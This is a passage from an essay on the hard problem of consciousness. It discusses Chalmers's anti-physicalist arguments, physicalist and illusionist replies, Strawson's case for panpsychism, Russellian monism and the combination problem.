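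Water seems to be a counterexample to the step from conceivable to possible. We can imagine that water is not H₂O, yet the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that this is impossible, because water is H₂O. Chalmers replies that we are imagining a possible world whose lakes contain some other clear, drinkable liquid, and wrongly calling that liquid water. He thinks we are not making the same mistake when we imagine zombies. A liquid can seem like water without being water, but anything that feels like pain is pain, so a world where nothing feels like pain has no pain in it.

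A physicalist who accepts all this can still say that consciousness is the one case where careful imagination misleads us about what is possible. Chalmers considers this exception ad hoc, since the main reason for making it is to save physicalism. But his case for the general rule, that careful imagination reliably shows what is possible, is not conclusive. The examples that support it, such as water and heat, are things whose nature scientists have already discovered, and we have no independent way to check whether the rule also holds for experience.

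### Structure and function

Chalmers's third argument applies most directly to neuroscience:

1. Physical accounts explain only structure and function.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain experience.
3. So no physical account can explain experience.

"Structure" here means how things are arranged in space and time, along with the mathematical form of properties such as charge. "Function" means what something does, such as causing a muscle to contract. To conclude that experience is not physical, one must also assume that whatever physics cannot explain is not physical.

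The argument depends on premise 2. Chalmers supports it by observing that although complex structures and behaviour can follow from simple ones, as chemistry follows from physics, the result is always more structure and behaviour. For example, someone who fully understands how the global workspace broadcasts a face can still ask why the broadcast comes with a feeling.

A future science might explain experience better than ours does. Thomas Nagel suggested that we are like the earliest Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. Chalmers replies that relativity and quantum mechanics gave physics new structures and new laws of change, and that any successor will presumably do the same. His reply makes it unlikely that more data of the present kind will close the gap between brain facts and experience. It is weaker against the possibility that a new concept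 will close it, because nobody can survey the concepts that science doesn't yet have. Russellian monists instead say that physics leaves out the inner nature of matter.

Chalmers also warns against using a word with two meanings to close the gap. One example is the argument that experience is just representation, and that neuroscience can explain representation. A smoke alarm represents smoke in the sense that it responds to smoke, and we can explain this kind of representation without explaining experience. If "representation" instead means having an experience *of* smoke, neuroscience has not yet explained it. "Information" and "perception" can cause the same confusion.

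Even if the three arguments succeed, they don't settle what to believe instead of physicalism. Chalmers concludes that experience is strongly emergent. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, doubt that adding new properties to an impersonal picture of the world is enough. It is true from everyone's point of view that Christian is seeing a beige screen, but "I am seeing a beige screen" holds only from his. They suggest that reality may include irreducibly first-personal facts, though we might then have to give up the idea of a single, coherent world that is the same from every perspective.

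### How physicalists reply

Physicalists disagree about what happens to Mary and about whether zombies make sense:

| Reply | What happens when Mary sees red? | Could there be zombies? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | She gains a skill but learns no new fact. | No. On reflection they are not even conceivable. |
| Two concepts | She learns an old fact in a new way. | No, although they are conceivable. |
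| Identity | She meets a brain process that she already knew about under another name. | No, although they are conceivable. |
| Illusionism | She seems to discover a special quality, but there is no such quality. | Yes. In the technical sense, we are zombies. |

The philosopher David Lewis defended the ability reply. Someone who reads every book about cycling will probably still fall off at the first attempt, and practice gives them a skill rather than a missing fact about bicycles. On this view, Mary likewise gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red. If that is all she gains, neuroscience could in principle explain everything about experience, and we feel a gap only because we mistake a skill for a fact.

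But knowing what a colour is like does not seem to be the same as having these abilities. A person comparing forty reds on a paint chart knows what each looks like while looking at it, but a minute later may be unable to recognise or imagine a particular one. A defender can say that the person has the ability to pick out that shade while it is in view. But Jackson's complaint about Fred was that we lack information about a property of his experience, and it is hard to see how a skill could make up for that. The ability reply works only if there is nothing left to know about how red looks, which Jackson disputes.

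According to the two-concepts reply, Mary does gain knowledge, but of a property she had already studied. In the room she thought of it as a pattern of neural activity. Now she can also think of it as "this" while having the experience. Some philosophers compare the new concept to the one we use when we recognise a kind of plant without knowing its name. Others think the experience itself forms part of the thought, much as a quotation contains the words it quotes. The two concepts work so differently that nobody can reason from one to the other, even if both refer to the same property.

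Chalmers (2007), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, says that this would give us "the next best thing" to a physical explanation of consciousness, a physical explanation of why we find a gap. That would block the inference from the gap to a non-physical world, but it would not explain why a given neural pattern feels the way it does. Chalmers doubts that the reply achieves even this much. If the new concept means only "this state", it leaves out what the state is like. Nor does being able to recognise something create a gap by itself, since a person who recognises a kind of cactus isn't left wondering how cactuses could be physical. He argues that no feature of these concepts is both simple enough for physics to explain and rich enough to account for what Mary learns.

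Identity theorists can say that it is a mistake to demand an explanation. If pain is a certain brain process, asking why the process comes with pain makes as little sense as asking why Clark Kent *is* Superman.

Chalmers replies that we could deduce that water is H₂O from a complete physical description of the world. The description would let us work out that H₂O molecules form a liquid that fills lakes and falls as rain, and so conclude that H₂O is water. He argues that nobody could deduce in this way that a brain process is pain, so that identity would have to be a basic principle. Since we find basic principles elsewhere only in the fundamental laws of nature, he thinks we should call it a law connecting two distinct things, the brain process and the pain. The philosophers Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that one could deduce even the facts about water from physics. If they are right,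 pain is less unusual than Chalmers believes.

Chalmers also says that people propose such identities mostly to save materialism. This is a little unfair, because identity also lets pain have physical effects despite Kim's exclusion argument. That is a good reason to believe in the identity, but it doesn't make the identity intelligible or explain why pain and a brain process seem so different. An identity theorist usually needs the two-concepts reply as well to do that.

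### Illusionism

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, asks what we should do if someone seems to move objects by thought alone. We could revise physics, try to explain the power with known forces, or look for the trick. He thinks we should look for the trick with consciousness too. In his account, the brain monitors its sensory states only partially and represents complex physical states as if they had simple, indescribable qualities. Dennett compared this to the icons on a computer screen, which help us use the machine although nothing inside it looks like a folder.

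Many physicalists accept a weaker version of this view. They think the felt quality of experience is real, but that we are wrong about some of its features, such as its being private or beyond description. Frankish replies that once we take away every feature that makes the quality puzzling, it is unclear what remains. Chalmers agrees that the weaker version leaves the hard problem unsolved. As long as pain feels like something, we can ask why it does, so an illusionist who wants to remove the problem has to deny that pain feels like anything.

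The obvious objection is that a seeming experience is already an experience. A traveller can seem to see an oasis where there is only sand, but it is hard to see how anyone could seem to be in pain without being in pain. The philosopher John Searle wrote that, for consciousness, "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

Frankish answers that "seem" has two meanings. If seeming to be in pain means having a state that feels like pain, Searle is obviously right. Illusionists instead mean that the brain represents itself as being in a state with a painful quality, which leads the person to believe and say that they are in pain. A representation does not need to have the quality it represents, just as the word "red" does not have to be red. Most people think they see everything in front of them in sharp detail, but experiments show that they miss large changes outside the small area they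 are attending to. Chalmers accepts such false judgements about experience as proof that illusionism is coherent, since a judgement does not have to be an experience.

Chalmers still thinks illusionism is false because people feel pain, and nobody would if strong illusionism were true. An illusionist will say that Chalmers is assuming what he has to prove, and that illusionism predicts he will find it obvious that people feel pain. Chalmers agrees about the prediction, but says his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds it obvious that people feel it.

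Frankish has a better reply than the charge of begging the question. We can think or talk about a pain only if the brain represents it, and any representation can be wrong. Chalmers says we are directly acquainted with our experiences, without any such intermediary. Frankish argues that even if we are, the certainty this gives us could never carry over to our thoughts or words, because they depend on fallible brain processes. This makes it harder to claim that the statement "I feel pain" could not be wrong, though it does not show that nobody feels pain.

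Love asks what first-person reports are evidence of, if Dennett is right that our intuitions about experience are not evidence. Frankish suggests treating these reports like remarks about King Lear's anguish. There was no anguish on the stage, but the remarks are clues to what happened in the performance, just as reports of experience are clues to what the brain is doing. He also allows that meditation might partly dispel the illusion. An illusionist can therefore be interested in meditators' reports without believing that they describe real qualities.

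### Why we say that experience is inexplicable

Chalmers uses the term "meta-problem" for the problem of explaining why we think consciousness is hard to explain. Saying things like "I can't see how this feeling could be physical" is a form of behaviour. If neuroscience can explain behaviour in general, it should be able to explain these remarks without mentioning experience.

Closer To Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness* quotes a proposal by Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson. In their view, the brain constantly infers what is causing its sensory signals. Some of these inferences, such as that something looks red, come between the raw signals and a settled view of the world. The brain may treat them as especially certain, even when it is unsure what is out there. A creature with such a brain could come to think of its experiences as a special realm, separate from physical things.

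Any solution also has to explain why only some mental states puzzle us. People can report believing that Canberra is in Australia, so the brain must keep track of its beliefs too. Yet hardly anyone finds it mysterious that such a belief could be physical. Monitoring one's own states is therefore not enough to produce the puzzlement, which would have to come from something about how the brain represents sensations in particular.

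Suppose that researchers find the mechanism. An illusionist could then argue as follows:

1. We can fully explain our beliefs about consciousness in a way that is independent of consciousness.
2. If we can explain a belief independently of what it is about, the belief is not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Some atheists argue similarly that we can explain belief in gods without assuming that there are any. But much depends on what "independent" means. A physicist could explain your belief that there is a table in front of you by describing only particles, without using the word "table". Your belief is still justified, because the particles make up the table and the table causes the belief. Likewise, a description of the mechanism might leave out the word "experience" even though experience is part of what makes the mechanism work.

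This defence is easiest for an identity theorist, who thinks the experience is part of the brain process that produces the report. Panpsychists can use it if they can show how experience in matter helps to produce our remarks about it. An epiphenomenalist, who thinks experience has no physical effects, cannot use it. On that view, a zombie philosopher would write the same books about consciousness for the same physical reasons, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says it would take a miracle for the books written in our world to be right. Even if psychophysical laws guarantee that the books match our experience, it seems lucky that we have those laws.

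White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that work on the meta-problem of why people find consciousness puzzling will settle much. Each main position has its own explanation, and he argues that we cannot choose between them without already having taken a side. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, thinks that explaining the puzzlement is the key to the whole subject and that ordinary physicalism can do it. White seems right that finding the mechanism behind the puzzlement would not by itself show whether anyone feels pain. But if brains like ours would produce this reaction in any case, people everywhere finding experience mysterious would no longer be evidence that it is non-physical.

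### The comparison with life

Dennett sharpens the comparison between consciousness and life. He imagines a vitalist, someone who believes that living things need a special force, who insists that biologists have still not explained life itself even after explaining growth, metabolism and reproduction. We would now think this vitalist confused, and Dennett suggests that Chalmers is making the same mistake.

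Chalmers replies that hardly any vitalists thought this way. They doubted that chemistry could explain what living things do, such as grow from an egg into a chicken. When biologists explained these functions, nothing remained that needed a special force. Broad, for example, was a vitalist who also thought consciousness irreducible, but he kept the two questions apart. He held that being alive just means behaving in certain ways, whereas we know of experience from our own case as well as from behaviour.

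The comparison with life is still a reason for caution, but it does not show that explaining functions will explain experience, because functions were all there was to explain about life. An illusionist will say that the same is true of consciousness and that we only think there is something more. The comparison does not help settle whether there is more to explain.

### Explaining experience one property at a time

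Anil Seth proposes that scientists take the properties of experience one by one and try to explain, predict and control each in terms of the brain and body. He calls this the "real problem" of consciousness, and offers it as an alternative both to attacking the hard problem directly and to ignoring experience and studying only behaviour.

For example, visual experience contains objects laid out in space, while a bad mood has no shape or location but feels unpleasant. Seth thinks the brain makes predictions in both cases. In vision, it predicts which objects are causing the signals from the eyes, and these objects have positions and would look different from another angle. In emotion, it predicts and regulates the state of the body, and what matters is whether the body is doing well or badly. If this is right, the difference between the two kinds of prediction helps explain why seeing a chair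 is so unlike feeling miserable.

*Consciousness science*, which Seth wrote with Cleeremans and Mudrik, says that a good theory should account for all the functional and experiential properties of consciousness. It recommends computational neurophenomenology, which combines mathematical models of the brain with careful descriptions of experience. Such work could give much better answers to questions such as why time seems to slow down in an accident or why an amputated hand can still hurt.

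Seth hopes that the hard problem will fade as these explanations accumulate, just as the mystery of life did, but he does not claim that this approach answers it. Critics can reply that the approach explains how experiences resemble and differ from one another, which is a matter of structure, and that premise 2 of the structure-and-function argument allows for this. We could know why vision is spatial and moods are not, and still wonder why either feels like anything. The approach could still make the gap smaller. If scientists could predict how an unfamiliar experience would compare with every familiar one, much less of its character would be left unexplained.

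### What would change anyone's mind

No brain scan or behavioural test could decide between these views directly, because a zombie would by definition give the same results as a conscious person. Love concludes that the nature of experience is not a scientific question, and that looking for a science of it is like looking for a science of the meaning of life. This goes further than Chalmers, who thinks scientists could discover laws linking brain states to experiences. Love asks how anyone could test such laws. Researchers could at least test them against people's reports, though an illusionist would say that the resulting laws were about reports.

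Each side can say what would count against its view. Chalmers would have to give up premise 2 of the structure-and-function argument if someone derived the look of an unfamiliar colour from neuroscience in a way that a person who had never seen the colour could follow. To accept illusionism, he would want an explanation of how a mind without phenomenal consciousness could be "like this", not just of why we say that it is. Physicalists would have to reconsider if particles in the brain disobeyed the known laws of physics in ways that matched people's experiences. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish asks people to judge illusionism by whether its research programme proves fruitful. If decades of work produced no plausible account of why we believe in phenomenal qualities, that would count against illusionism.

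Illusionists can therefore hope to win the debate by explaining everything that people say and believe about experience. For Chalmers, this would leave out what he most wants to explain. He admits that the debate comes down to an intuition that there is something more than function, and says this intuition is supported by a kind of observation rather than an argument. Frankish has the same intuition but does not trust it. Physicalists who think that pain is both real and a brain process are as confident as Chalmers that people feel pain, but less confident that what we can imagine shows what is possible.

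## Judging the argument that matter itself involves experience

Many physicalists are certain both that pain is real and that it is a brain process. In *Realistic Monism*, the philosopher Galen Strawson (2006) agrees, but argues that anyone who accepts both claims must also accept that matter itself involves experience. A journal published the paper with seventeen commentaries, and all but one were critical, according to Leopold Stubenberg's review of the resulting book. Strawson's reply to them, *Panpsychism?* (2006), is almost a hundred pages long.

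### The argument in steps

Strawson reasons roughly as follows:

1. Experience is real.
2. Everything real is physical, so experience is physical.
3. Everything physical consists of fundamental constituents, such as particles, fields or strings.
4. Experience cannot arise from constituents that are wholly without experience.
5. So at least some fundamental constituents involve experience.

"Real" here means existing in space or time, which leaves out numbers. Step 1 rules out illusionism, which Strawson considers the strangest idea in the history of human thought. He thinks that anyone who defines experience entirely in non-experiential terms also denies that it exists. Stubenberg reports that the commentator Georges Rey happily accepts this charge. Another commentator, William Lycan, insists that one can explain experience in other terms without denying it.

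Step 5 says only that some constituents involve experience, whereas panpsychists usually say that all of them do. Strawson admits that someone could accept step 5 but deny that all constituents involve experience, perhaps limiting it to those with an electric charge. He thinks such a deep division in nature is unlikely, but ruling it out requires an extra assumption. He does not think that a stone or a table feels anything. He says we cannot imagine what particles' experience is like, though it need not be faint.

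### What "physical" means in step 2

Strawson explains "physical" by example rather than by definition, using the word for whatever general kind of stuff tables, chairs and experiences all are. If electrons turned out to involve experience, that would be a discovery about the physical.

Macpherson (2006), in *Property Dualism and the Merits of Solutions to the Mind-Body Problem*, objects that most physicalists take physicalism to mean that a completed physics will explain everything and that none of the basic things in it will be mental. Strawson is a property dualist by this standard. The identity theorist J. J. C. Smart (2006), in *Ockhamist Comments on Strawson*, also says that Strawson "is not really a physicalist". Colin McGinn, quoted by Stubenberg, complains that one might as well call ocean waves spiritual.

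Strawson replies that he cares little about the label and would accept "realistic monism" instead. He also stresses that he is addressing people who already call themselves physicalists. But if they use that word as Macpherson says they do, their view already rules out his conclusion. They could take his argument as a reason to doubt step 4, or to give up physicalism, without agreeing that physicalism leads to panpsychism.

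In his reply to the commentators, Strawson drops the word "physical" and rebuilds the argument. He reasons that there is only one basic kind of reality, and experience is real, so all reality is experiential. What is experiential cannot also be wholly non-experiential, so nothing non-experiential exists. This conclusion is stronger than the original one, which allowed matter to have non-experiential properties too. An illusionist can use the same reasoning to start from non-experiential matter and conclude that there is no experience. Strawson answers that only the existence of experience is beyond doubt. That is a fair reply to an illusionist, but it does not help against a dualist, who rejects the premise that there is only one basic kind of reality. Macpherson points out that Strawson assumes this premise without arguing for it.

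### Why liquidity seems different

Water can be liquid even though no single water molecule is. Its molecules slide past one another instead of locking into a rigid lattice, and this movement is all that being liquid amounts to. Liquidity is therefore the same kind of property as the shape, size, charge and motion that explain it. Strawson compares this to making a cricket team from eleven things that are not cricket teams.

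An explanation of how experience emerges from wholly non-experiential matter would have to start with shape, size, charge and motion and end with something like the look of red. Strawson thinks that if one thing really emerges from another, something about the original thing must account for what emerges, so that God at least could see why it appears, even if human beings could not. In effect, he accepts weak emergence and rejects strong emergence.

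Strawson offers two comparisons to show that some kinds of emergence are impossible. He thinks that things with a size could not emerge from points that have none, and that space could not emerge from something that isn't spatial. Some physicists take seriously the idea that space does emerge in this way. Strawson says that if they are right, space was not a good comparison for experience. This protects his view from developments in physics, but it also means that the comparison gives the view very little support. He admits that his only further reply to someone who questions his "can't" is an appeal to simplicity.

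Strawson also thinks that liquidity becomes a good comparison again once the constituents have experience, since complex experience could then emerge from simple experience. Carruthers and Schechter disagree in *Can panpsychism bridge the explanatory gap?*. Suppose you knew what every particle in a person's brain felt. You could apparently still conceive of a creature with the same particles in the same arrangement, each feeling the same thing, that had no experience of its own. By contrast, nobody who understands how water molecules move can conceive of them moving that way without forming a liquid. Strawson replies that leaving this step unexplained is not nearly as bad as leaving unexplained how experience comes from no experience. He may be right, but he concedes that panpsychism has a gap of its own, which philosophers call the combination problem.

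### Whether emergence can be brute

Emergence is brute if nothing about the lower-level things accounts for what emerges from them. Strawson says that brute emergence would be a miracle every time it happened. Frank Jackson suggests in his commentary that basic laws of nature may lead from complex arrangements of non-conscious things to consciousness. Stubenberg suspects that this would still be brute emergence.

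Jackson suggests that pain might appear because of a basic law of nature. If so, brute emergence isn't a miracle, because a miracle breaks a law of nature. Strawson allows that the basic properties of particles may have no explanation, and it isn't obvious why a basic law would need one. He could reply that pain would then not truly "emerge" from matter, because it would also depend on the extra law. But Chalmers, who believes in such laws, could keep them without calling the result "emergence".

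Strawson also argues that if emergence can be brute, anything could come from anything, including gold from dross and real objects from abstract ones such as numbers. But accepting one unexplained law doesn't require accepting every imaginable law. We have good evidence that experience regularly accompanies certain brain states, but no evidence that objects come from numbers.

Macpherson asks why human experience has to emerge from anything. She suggests that the experience of seeing red might be a basic property that attaches to matter arranged in the right way. McGinn makes a similar suggestion. Strawson replies that physicalists already accept what Sam Coleman calls "smallism", the view that the facts about the smallest things determine all the other facts. This is a good answer to physicalists, but it gives strong emergentists no reason to accept smallism. Macpherson admits that her alternative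 doesn't explain why experience seems to attach only to certain arrangements of matter. But she thinks Strawson's view contains mysteries at least as large, since it adds the experiences of particles without explaining much about how ours arise from them.

Other commentators think we know too little about matter to say what could emerge from it. David Rosenthal suggests that once we know the laws governing experience, its emergence from neurons may seem no stranger than that of liquidity from molecules. Daniel Stoljar points out that Strawson himself insists we know very little about the nature of matter, and asks how Strawson can then know that non-experiential matter could never produce experience.

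Strawson answers that our ignorance is deep but not total. He also concedes that step 4 rests on an intuition he cannot prove. In a later commentary, *Underestimating the World*, Stoljar says that the two claims are compatible, but that if we are ignorant of the relevant features of matter, we lose our reason for thinking that consciousness is basic. Broad's mistaken belief that the properties of silver chloride were irreducible is a warning. Strawson would say that experience is different because no amount of further structure could produce it. But the features we don't know about may not be structural, and step 4 is plausible only if none of them could produce experience.

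### What physics leaves out

Strawson's other route to panpsychism comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington, who developed it in the late 1920s. It can be set out like this:

1. Physics describes what matter does, but not what it is in itself.
2. Matter must have some inner nature in addition to what it does.
3. Each of us knows something about the inner nature of one piece of matter, our own brain, and it involves experience.
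4. So the best guess is that the inner nature of other matter is similar.

In *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism*, Goff illustrates the first premise with an electron. Physicists say it has negative charge, which means roughly that it repels other things with negative charge and attracts things with positive charge. They also say it has mass, which means that it resists acceleration and attracts other things with mass. Goff compares physics to a mathematical model in economics, which can show that sales fall when the price rises without showing what people are buying and selling.

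Eddington said that physicists know atoms only through instrument readings. A brain also produces such readings, but its owner knows that experience lies behind them. Eddington thought it "rather silly" to suppose that matter's nature is incompatible with thought and then to wonder where thought comes from. He concluded only that the nature of matter is continuous with what we find in ourselves, not that all matter thinks.

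Lycan rejects the second premise, suggesting that there may be nothing more to a particle than its relations to other things. Goff and many others find this unintelligible because they think something must stand in those relations. William Seager concludes that Strawson's argument fails if Lycan's view is correct, but he also lists six difficulties for that view. Rosenthal instead doubts the first premise and says that physicists learn more than structure when they learn about mass, spin and charge. Strawson replies that we know these properties only through the mathematics.

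The third premise assumes that an experience is the inner nature of a brain state. A dualist would say that introspection gives us knowledge of the mind but not of the brain. So this argument, like Strawson's main one, is addressed to people who already think that experience and brain activity are the same thing.

### Russellian monism and the causes of behaviour

The resulting view is called Russellian monism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* describes it as the view that certain properties underlie the structure that physics describes and may at least partly constitute consciousness. *What is Russellian Monism?*, by Alter and Nagasawa, discusses a version in which these underlying properties are experiences. What physicists call mass would then be a very simple form of experience that they know only by its effects.

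This view avoids Kim's exclusion argument as the identity theory does, by saying that the pain that makes someone take a hand out of a hot bath is the brain state N. Neuroscientists describe N by what it does, while the person in the bath feels the same state as pain. On this view, the neurons obey the known laws of physics, with no added force. Strawson says that panpsychists need not change those laws, because they disagree with other people only about the nature of the things that obey them.

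Goff explains that Russellian monism and the ordinary identity theory differ over whether we could deduce the pain from a complete description of N that included its inner nature. Russellian monists think we could, and that we can't now only because neuroscience leaves the inner nature out. Physicalists who rely on the two-concepts reply think we still couldn't, because the obstacle lies at least partly in our concept of pain.

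It is less clear that Russellian monism explains why pain in particular makes people withdraw their hands. If N's inner nature had been a pleasant tickle and N had obeyed the same laws, the hand would still have left the water. Strawson would deny that this is possible, because he thinks what a thing can cause is part of its nature. If he is right, nothing with the inner nature of a tickle could do exactly what N does, but he doesn't explain why a state with N's effects has to hurt.

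Goff also doubts that the experiences of particles make up human experience, which is the version that most simply makes pain a cause. He finds it implausible and perhaps incoherent. He prefers a version in which human experience emerges from simpler experience in an intelligible way, although he accepts that it lacks some of the advantages Chalmers claims for the first.

### Goff's argument from simplicity

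The philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis also thought that matter has an inner nature that physics does not reveal, but neither was a panpsychist. Our ignorance of this inner nature is not by itself a reason to think that it is experience. Goff's main reason for thinking so is simplicity, since this one assumption would explain both what matter is in itself and where our own experience comes from.

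In his popular writing, Goff also argues that matter outside the brain involves experience. He reasons that the only inner nature we know anything about involves experience, and we have no evidence of a second kind, so the simpler theory is that all matter has the same kind. Goff accepts that panpsychism sounds crazy, but thinks this is little reason to reject it, since other well-supported theories sound crazy too.

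The argument relies on evidence from a single, unusual case, our own brains. We learn about the inner nature of matter only by having experiences, so we would find experience only in our own brains whether or not other matter had any. Brains are also organised very differently from most matter, and someone who had examined only the matter in living things might conclude, by similar reasoning, that all matter is alive.

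Panpsychists will say that the comparison with life fails because the arrangement of matter can explain life but not experience. This objection repeats step 4 of Strawson's argument. If non-experiential matter can produce experience when arranged in the right way, we should not expect the matter in a rock to involve experience just because the matter in a brain does. Simplicity therefore supports panpsychism only modestly unless we already have reason to accept step 4.

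Smart thinks simplicity favours his own identity theory, which gives experiences no non-physical properties. Strawson replies that nobody can simplify a theory by cutting out experience, the one thing we know for certain to exist. But Smart says that experiences exist, because they are brain processes. So they disagree about whether Smart's account leaves out how experiences feel, and if it does, its simplicity is no reason to prefer it.

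### Basic properties that are not experiences

Panprotopsychism is the view that the basic properties of matter are not experiences but produce experience when they combine in certain ways. An electron would have no experience, but it would have some unknown property that helps to produce experience in a brain. Panprotopsychists therefore don't have to say that particles feel anything.

Strawson thinks this view only renames the problem. If the basic properties already involve experience, the view is panpsychism, and if they don't, we still have no idea how experience could come from them. He considers the comparison with water, whose molecules are "proto-liquid" without being liquid, but replies that liquidity involves only more properties of the same general kind as those the molecules already have.

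Stoljar agrees with Strawson that if human consciousness derives from more basic things, those things must have a nature that can produce it. But he thinks this shows at most that panprotopsychism is true, and he considers even that name misleading, because the basic things must also be able to combine to produce chicken salt and the Promenade des Anglais, and nobody calls them "proto-salt" for that reason.

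Stoljar is right that a capacity to produce experience does not have to be an experience. Panprotopsychism still makes a substantial claim if, as Goff holds, Russellian monists think that fully knowing the basic properties would let us deduce what people experience. Experience would then be weakly emergent, although not from anything physicists now describe. Some supporters count such views as physicalist, and Alter and Coleman say in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties* that this physicalist variety is part of the reason for the recent interest in Russellian monism. The weakness of panprotopsychism is that its supporters cannot say what the basic properties are, whereas panpsychists can at least point to experience as an example of what they mean.

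### Starting with the whole universe

Strawson's argument assumes many fundamental constituents. Cosmopsychists reject this and say that the basic subject of experience is the universe as a whole. On their view, human minds depend on the mind of the universe rather than on the experiences of particles. One example is Simpson's theory, which locates mental properties in the whole cosmos.

In a footnote, Strawson says that cosmology raises serious doubts about whether there are many basic things. There may be only one, such as spacetime or whatever underlies it, an idea he associates with Spinoza. Closer to Truth's *Strawson's Realistic Monism and Real Materialism* quotes him more recently as "attracted to" the view that the universe is a single thing. If the universe is a single thing and all reality involves experience, then the universe involves experience. It would not follow that the universe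 has a single point of view. It might contain many separate experiences without having one of its own, as a lake can have many separate waves.

Cosmopsychists avoid having to explain how the experiences of particles combine into a human mind, but they have to explain how one universal mind could contain many human ones. William James struggled with this question for years. If a universal mind includes your toothache and your neighbour's enjoyment of breakfast, it presumably has both experiences, yet you feel only the toothache.

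## Checking whether panpsychism can explain human minds and be tested

Panpsychists who start from particles face the combination problem, which is the opposite of the problem cosmopsychists face. Even if every particle in a brain had its own experience, these panpsychists would still need to explain why there is also a person who sees the kitchen, smells the toast and hears the radio all at once.

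### James's twelve men

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James asked readers to imagine telling each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. James thought that feelings, likewise, would each remain the same if a hundred of them were put together. A consciousness of the whole group would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could deduce it from the others.

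James understood why people wanted feelings to combine. He wrote that for evolution to work smoothly, some consciousness must have existed from the beginning. The philosopher Herbert Spencer thought he had found an example of feelings combining. People hear up to about sixteen taps a second as separate noises and faster taps as a continuous tone, which Spencer took to consist of many tiny feelings. James replied that the taps could merge in the nerves before anyone feels anything, much as a rapid series of electric shocks makes a frog's muscle contract steadily instead of twitching.

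He added that if feelings could merge by themselves, cutting the nerves between two parts of the brain should make no difference. Split-brain patients later showed that it does. A panpsychist can answer that experiences combine only when the right physical connection links them, but then has to say which connection that is.

Goff points out in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem* that James did not believe that *anything* really combines. James thought that water was just the old hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position. Few philosophers now agree, so they need another reason to think that bricks can combine but minds cannot. Goff once argued that seven stacked Lego bricks must form a tower, whereas seven people could each see one colour of the spectrum without there being an eighth who sees white. He now admits that one can coherently deny that the tower exists.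 But he thinks that we fully grasp what an experience is by having it and have no such grasp of plastic, so what we can imagine about experiences is a better guide to what is possible than what we can imagine about Lego.

### Subjects, qualities and structure

Chalmers's *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* divides the problem into three. The twelve men illustrate the problem of subjects, which is to explain how small minds could add up to a larger one.

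Panpsychism also has trouble explaining the variety of qualities in human experience. Physics has only a handful of basic properties, such as mass and charge. If each of these is a simple kind of experience, as many panpsychists believe, a handful of qualities has to produce the taste of coffee, the sound of a violin and every shade of red. A surface that is both reddish and whitish all over looks pink, but one mind's experience of red and another's of white do not combine into a third mind's experience of pink. A panpsychist could say that particles already have the full range of qualities, but then qualities would far outnumber physical properties, and most of them would apparently have no effects.

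The remaining problem is that experience and the brain seem to have different structures. When you look down a street, your experience has a smooth sky at the top and houses on either side, but the particles in your brain are arranged very differently. If mass and charge are experiences, one would expect them to combine into something structured like a brain, not like a street. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that visual experience matches the information in the brain rather than the positions of its particles. An emergentist could readily say the same, but it is hard to see why tiny experiences should combine according to information when the matter they belong to combines in space.

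A full solution has to deal with all three problems, and an answer to one can make another worse.

### Goff's objection to Strawson

Strawson turned to panpsychism to avoid brute emergence. Goff (2006), in *Experiences Don't Sum*, replied that Strawson's own view needs emergence of the same kind. If each of a billion particles in a brain feels slightly pained, there are a billion slightly pained subjects, and it is a mystery why there should be one more. Goff found the emergence of this extra subject as "brute and miraculous" as the emergence of experience from matter that has none.

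Strawson could say that God understands how the particles' experiences combine even though we do not. Goff thinks Strawson cannot give this reply. Strawson rejects the view that pain is an ordinary physical process partly because he thinks that having an experience reveals its nature. If so, having an experience should also reveal that it consists of billions of smaller ones, but it doesn't. If we can have an experience without learning that it consists of smaller ones, perhaps we can also have one without learning that it is nothing more than neurons firing.

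One possible reply is that introspection reveals what pain is, but not what makes it up on a particular occasion. Chalmers thinks this may be the best reply to a similar argument. It makes panpsychism consistent but doesn't explain how the combination works.

Goff also argued that combination leads to a contradiction. In his example, ten subjects, each with a slight pain, together make up one subject in severe pain. If the small pains are parts of the large one, the large subject should feel the slight pain that each small subject feels, but it feels severe pain instead. This argument assumes that an experience must feel the same inside a larger experience as it does alone. A panpsychist can reject that assumption, but it is then unclear in what sense the small pains still exist.

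### Bonding

Goff later proposed an answer to his own objection. His earlier argument shows that subjects do not produce a further subject merely by existing, but they might produce one when they stand in some special relation, which he calls phenomenal bonding. Similarly, the parts of a car engine make an engine only when someone puts them together correctly.

Goff cannot say what this relation is like. He thinks this is unsurprising, since each of us can introspect only one mind and so never observes how two minds are related. The relation might be the hidden nature of one that physicists already describe, such as distance. He accepts that being unable to describe the relation makes his view "a kind of mysterianism", but thinks panpsychism is attractive enough in other ways to justify believing in it.

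The difficulty is to find a bonding relation that holds within a person but doesn't extend beyond them. Distance can't be that relation, because everything in the universe is at some distance from everything else. Chalmers argues that if bonding A to B and B to C puts all three in one mind, the whole universe may be a single subject. If it doesn't, there will be a vast number of tiny overlapping subjects and perhaps no human ones. He still considers bonding one of the more promising answers.

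It is also unclear when bonding would begin. Common sense suggests that particles form a subject when they form an organism, but there is no exact moment at which a sperm and an egg become an organism. A man can be borderline tall because nobody has fixed an exact height for tallness. It is much harder to understand how it could be borderline whether a subject exists, and this is a problem for emergentists too.

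I don't think bonding gives panpsychists an advantage. Goff has described what the relation would do without identifying it, and a physicalist could just as well say that some unknown relation between non-conscious neurons produces experience.

### Fusion and emergence

Another proposal is that small subjects fuse into a large one and cease to exist, as two drops of water become one. The brain then doesn't contain many tiny minds. But if the small subjects no longer exist, the large one does not consist of them, and Chalmers concludes that it must be a new fundamental thing. The closest parallel in physics is entanglement, in which two particles share a quantum state that does not reduce to a separate state for each.

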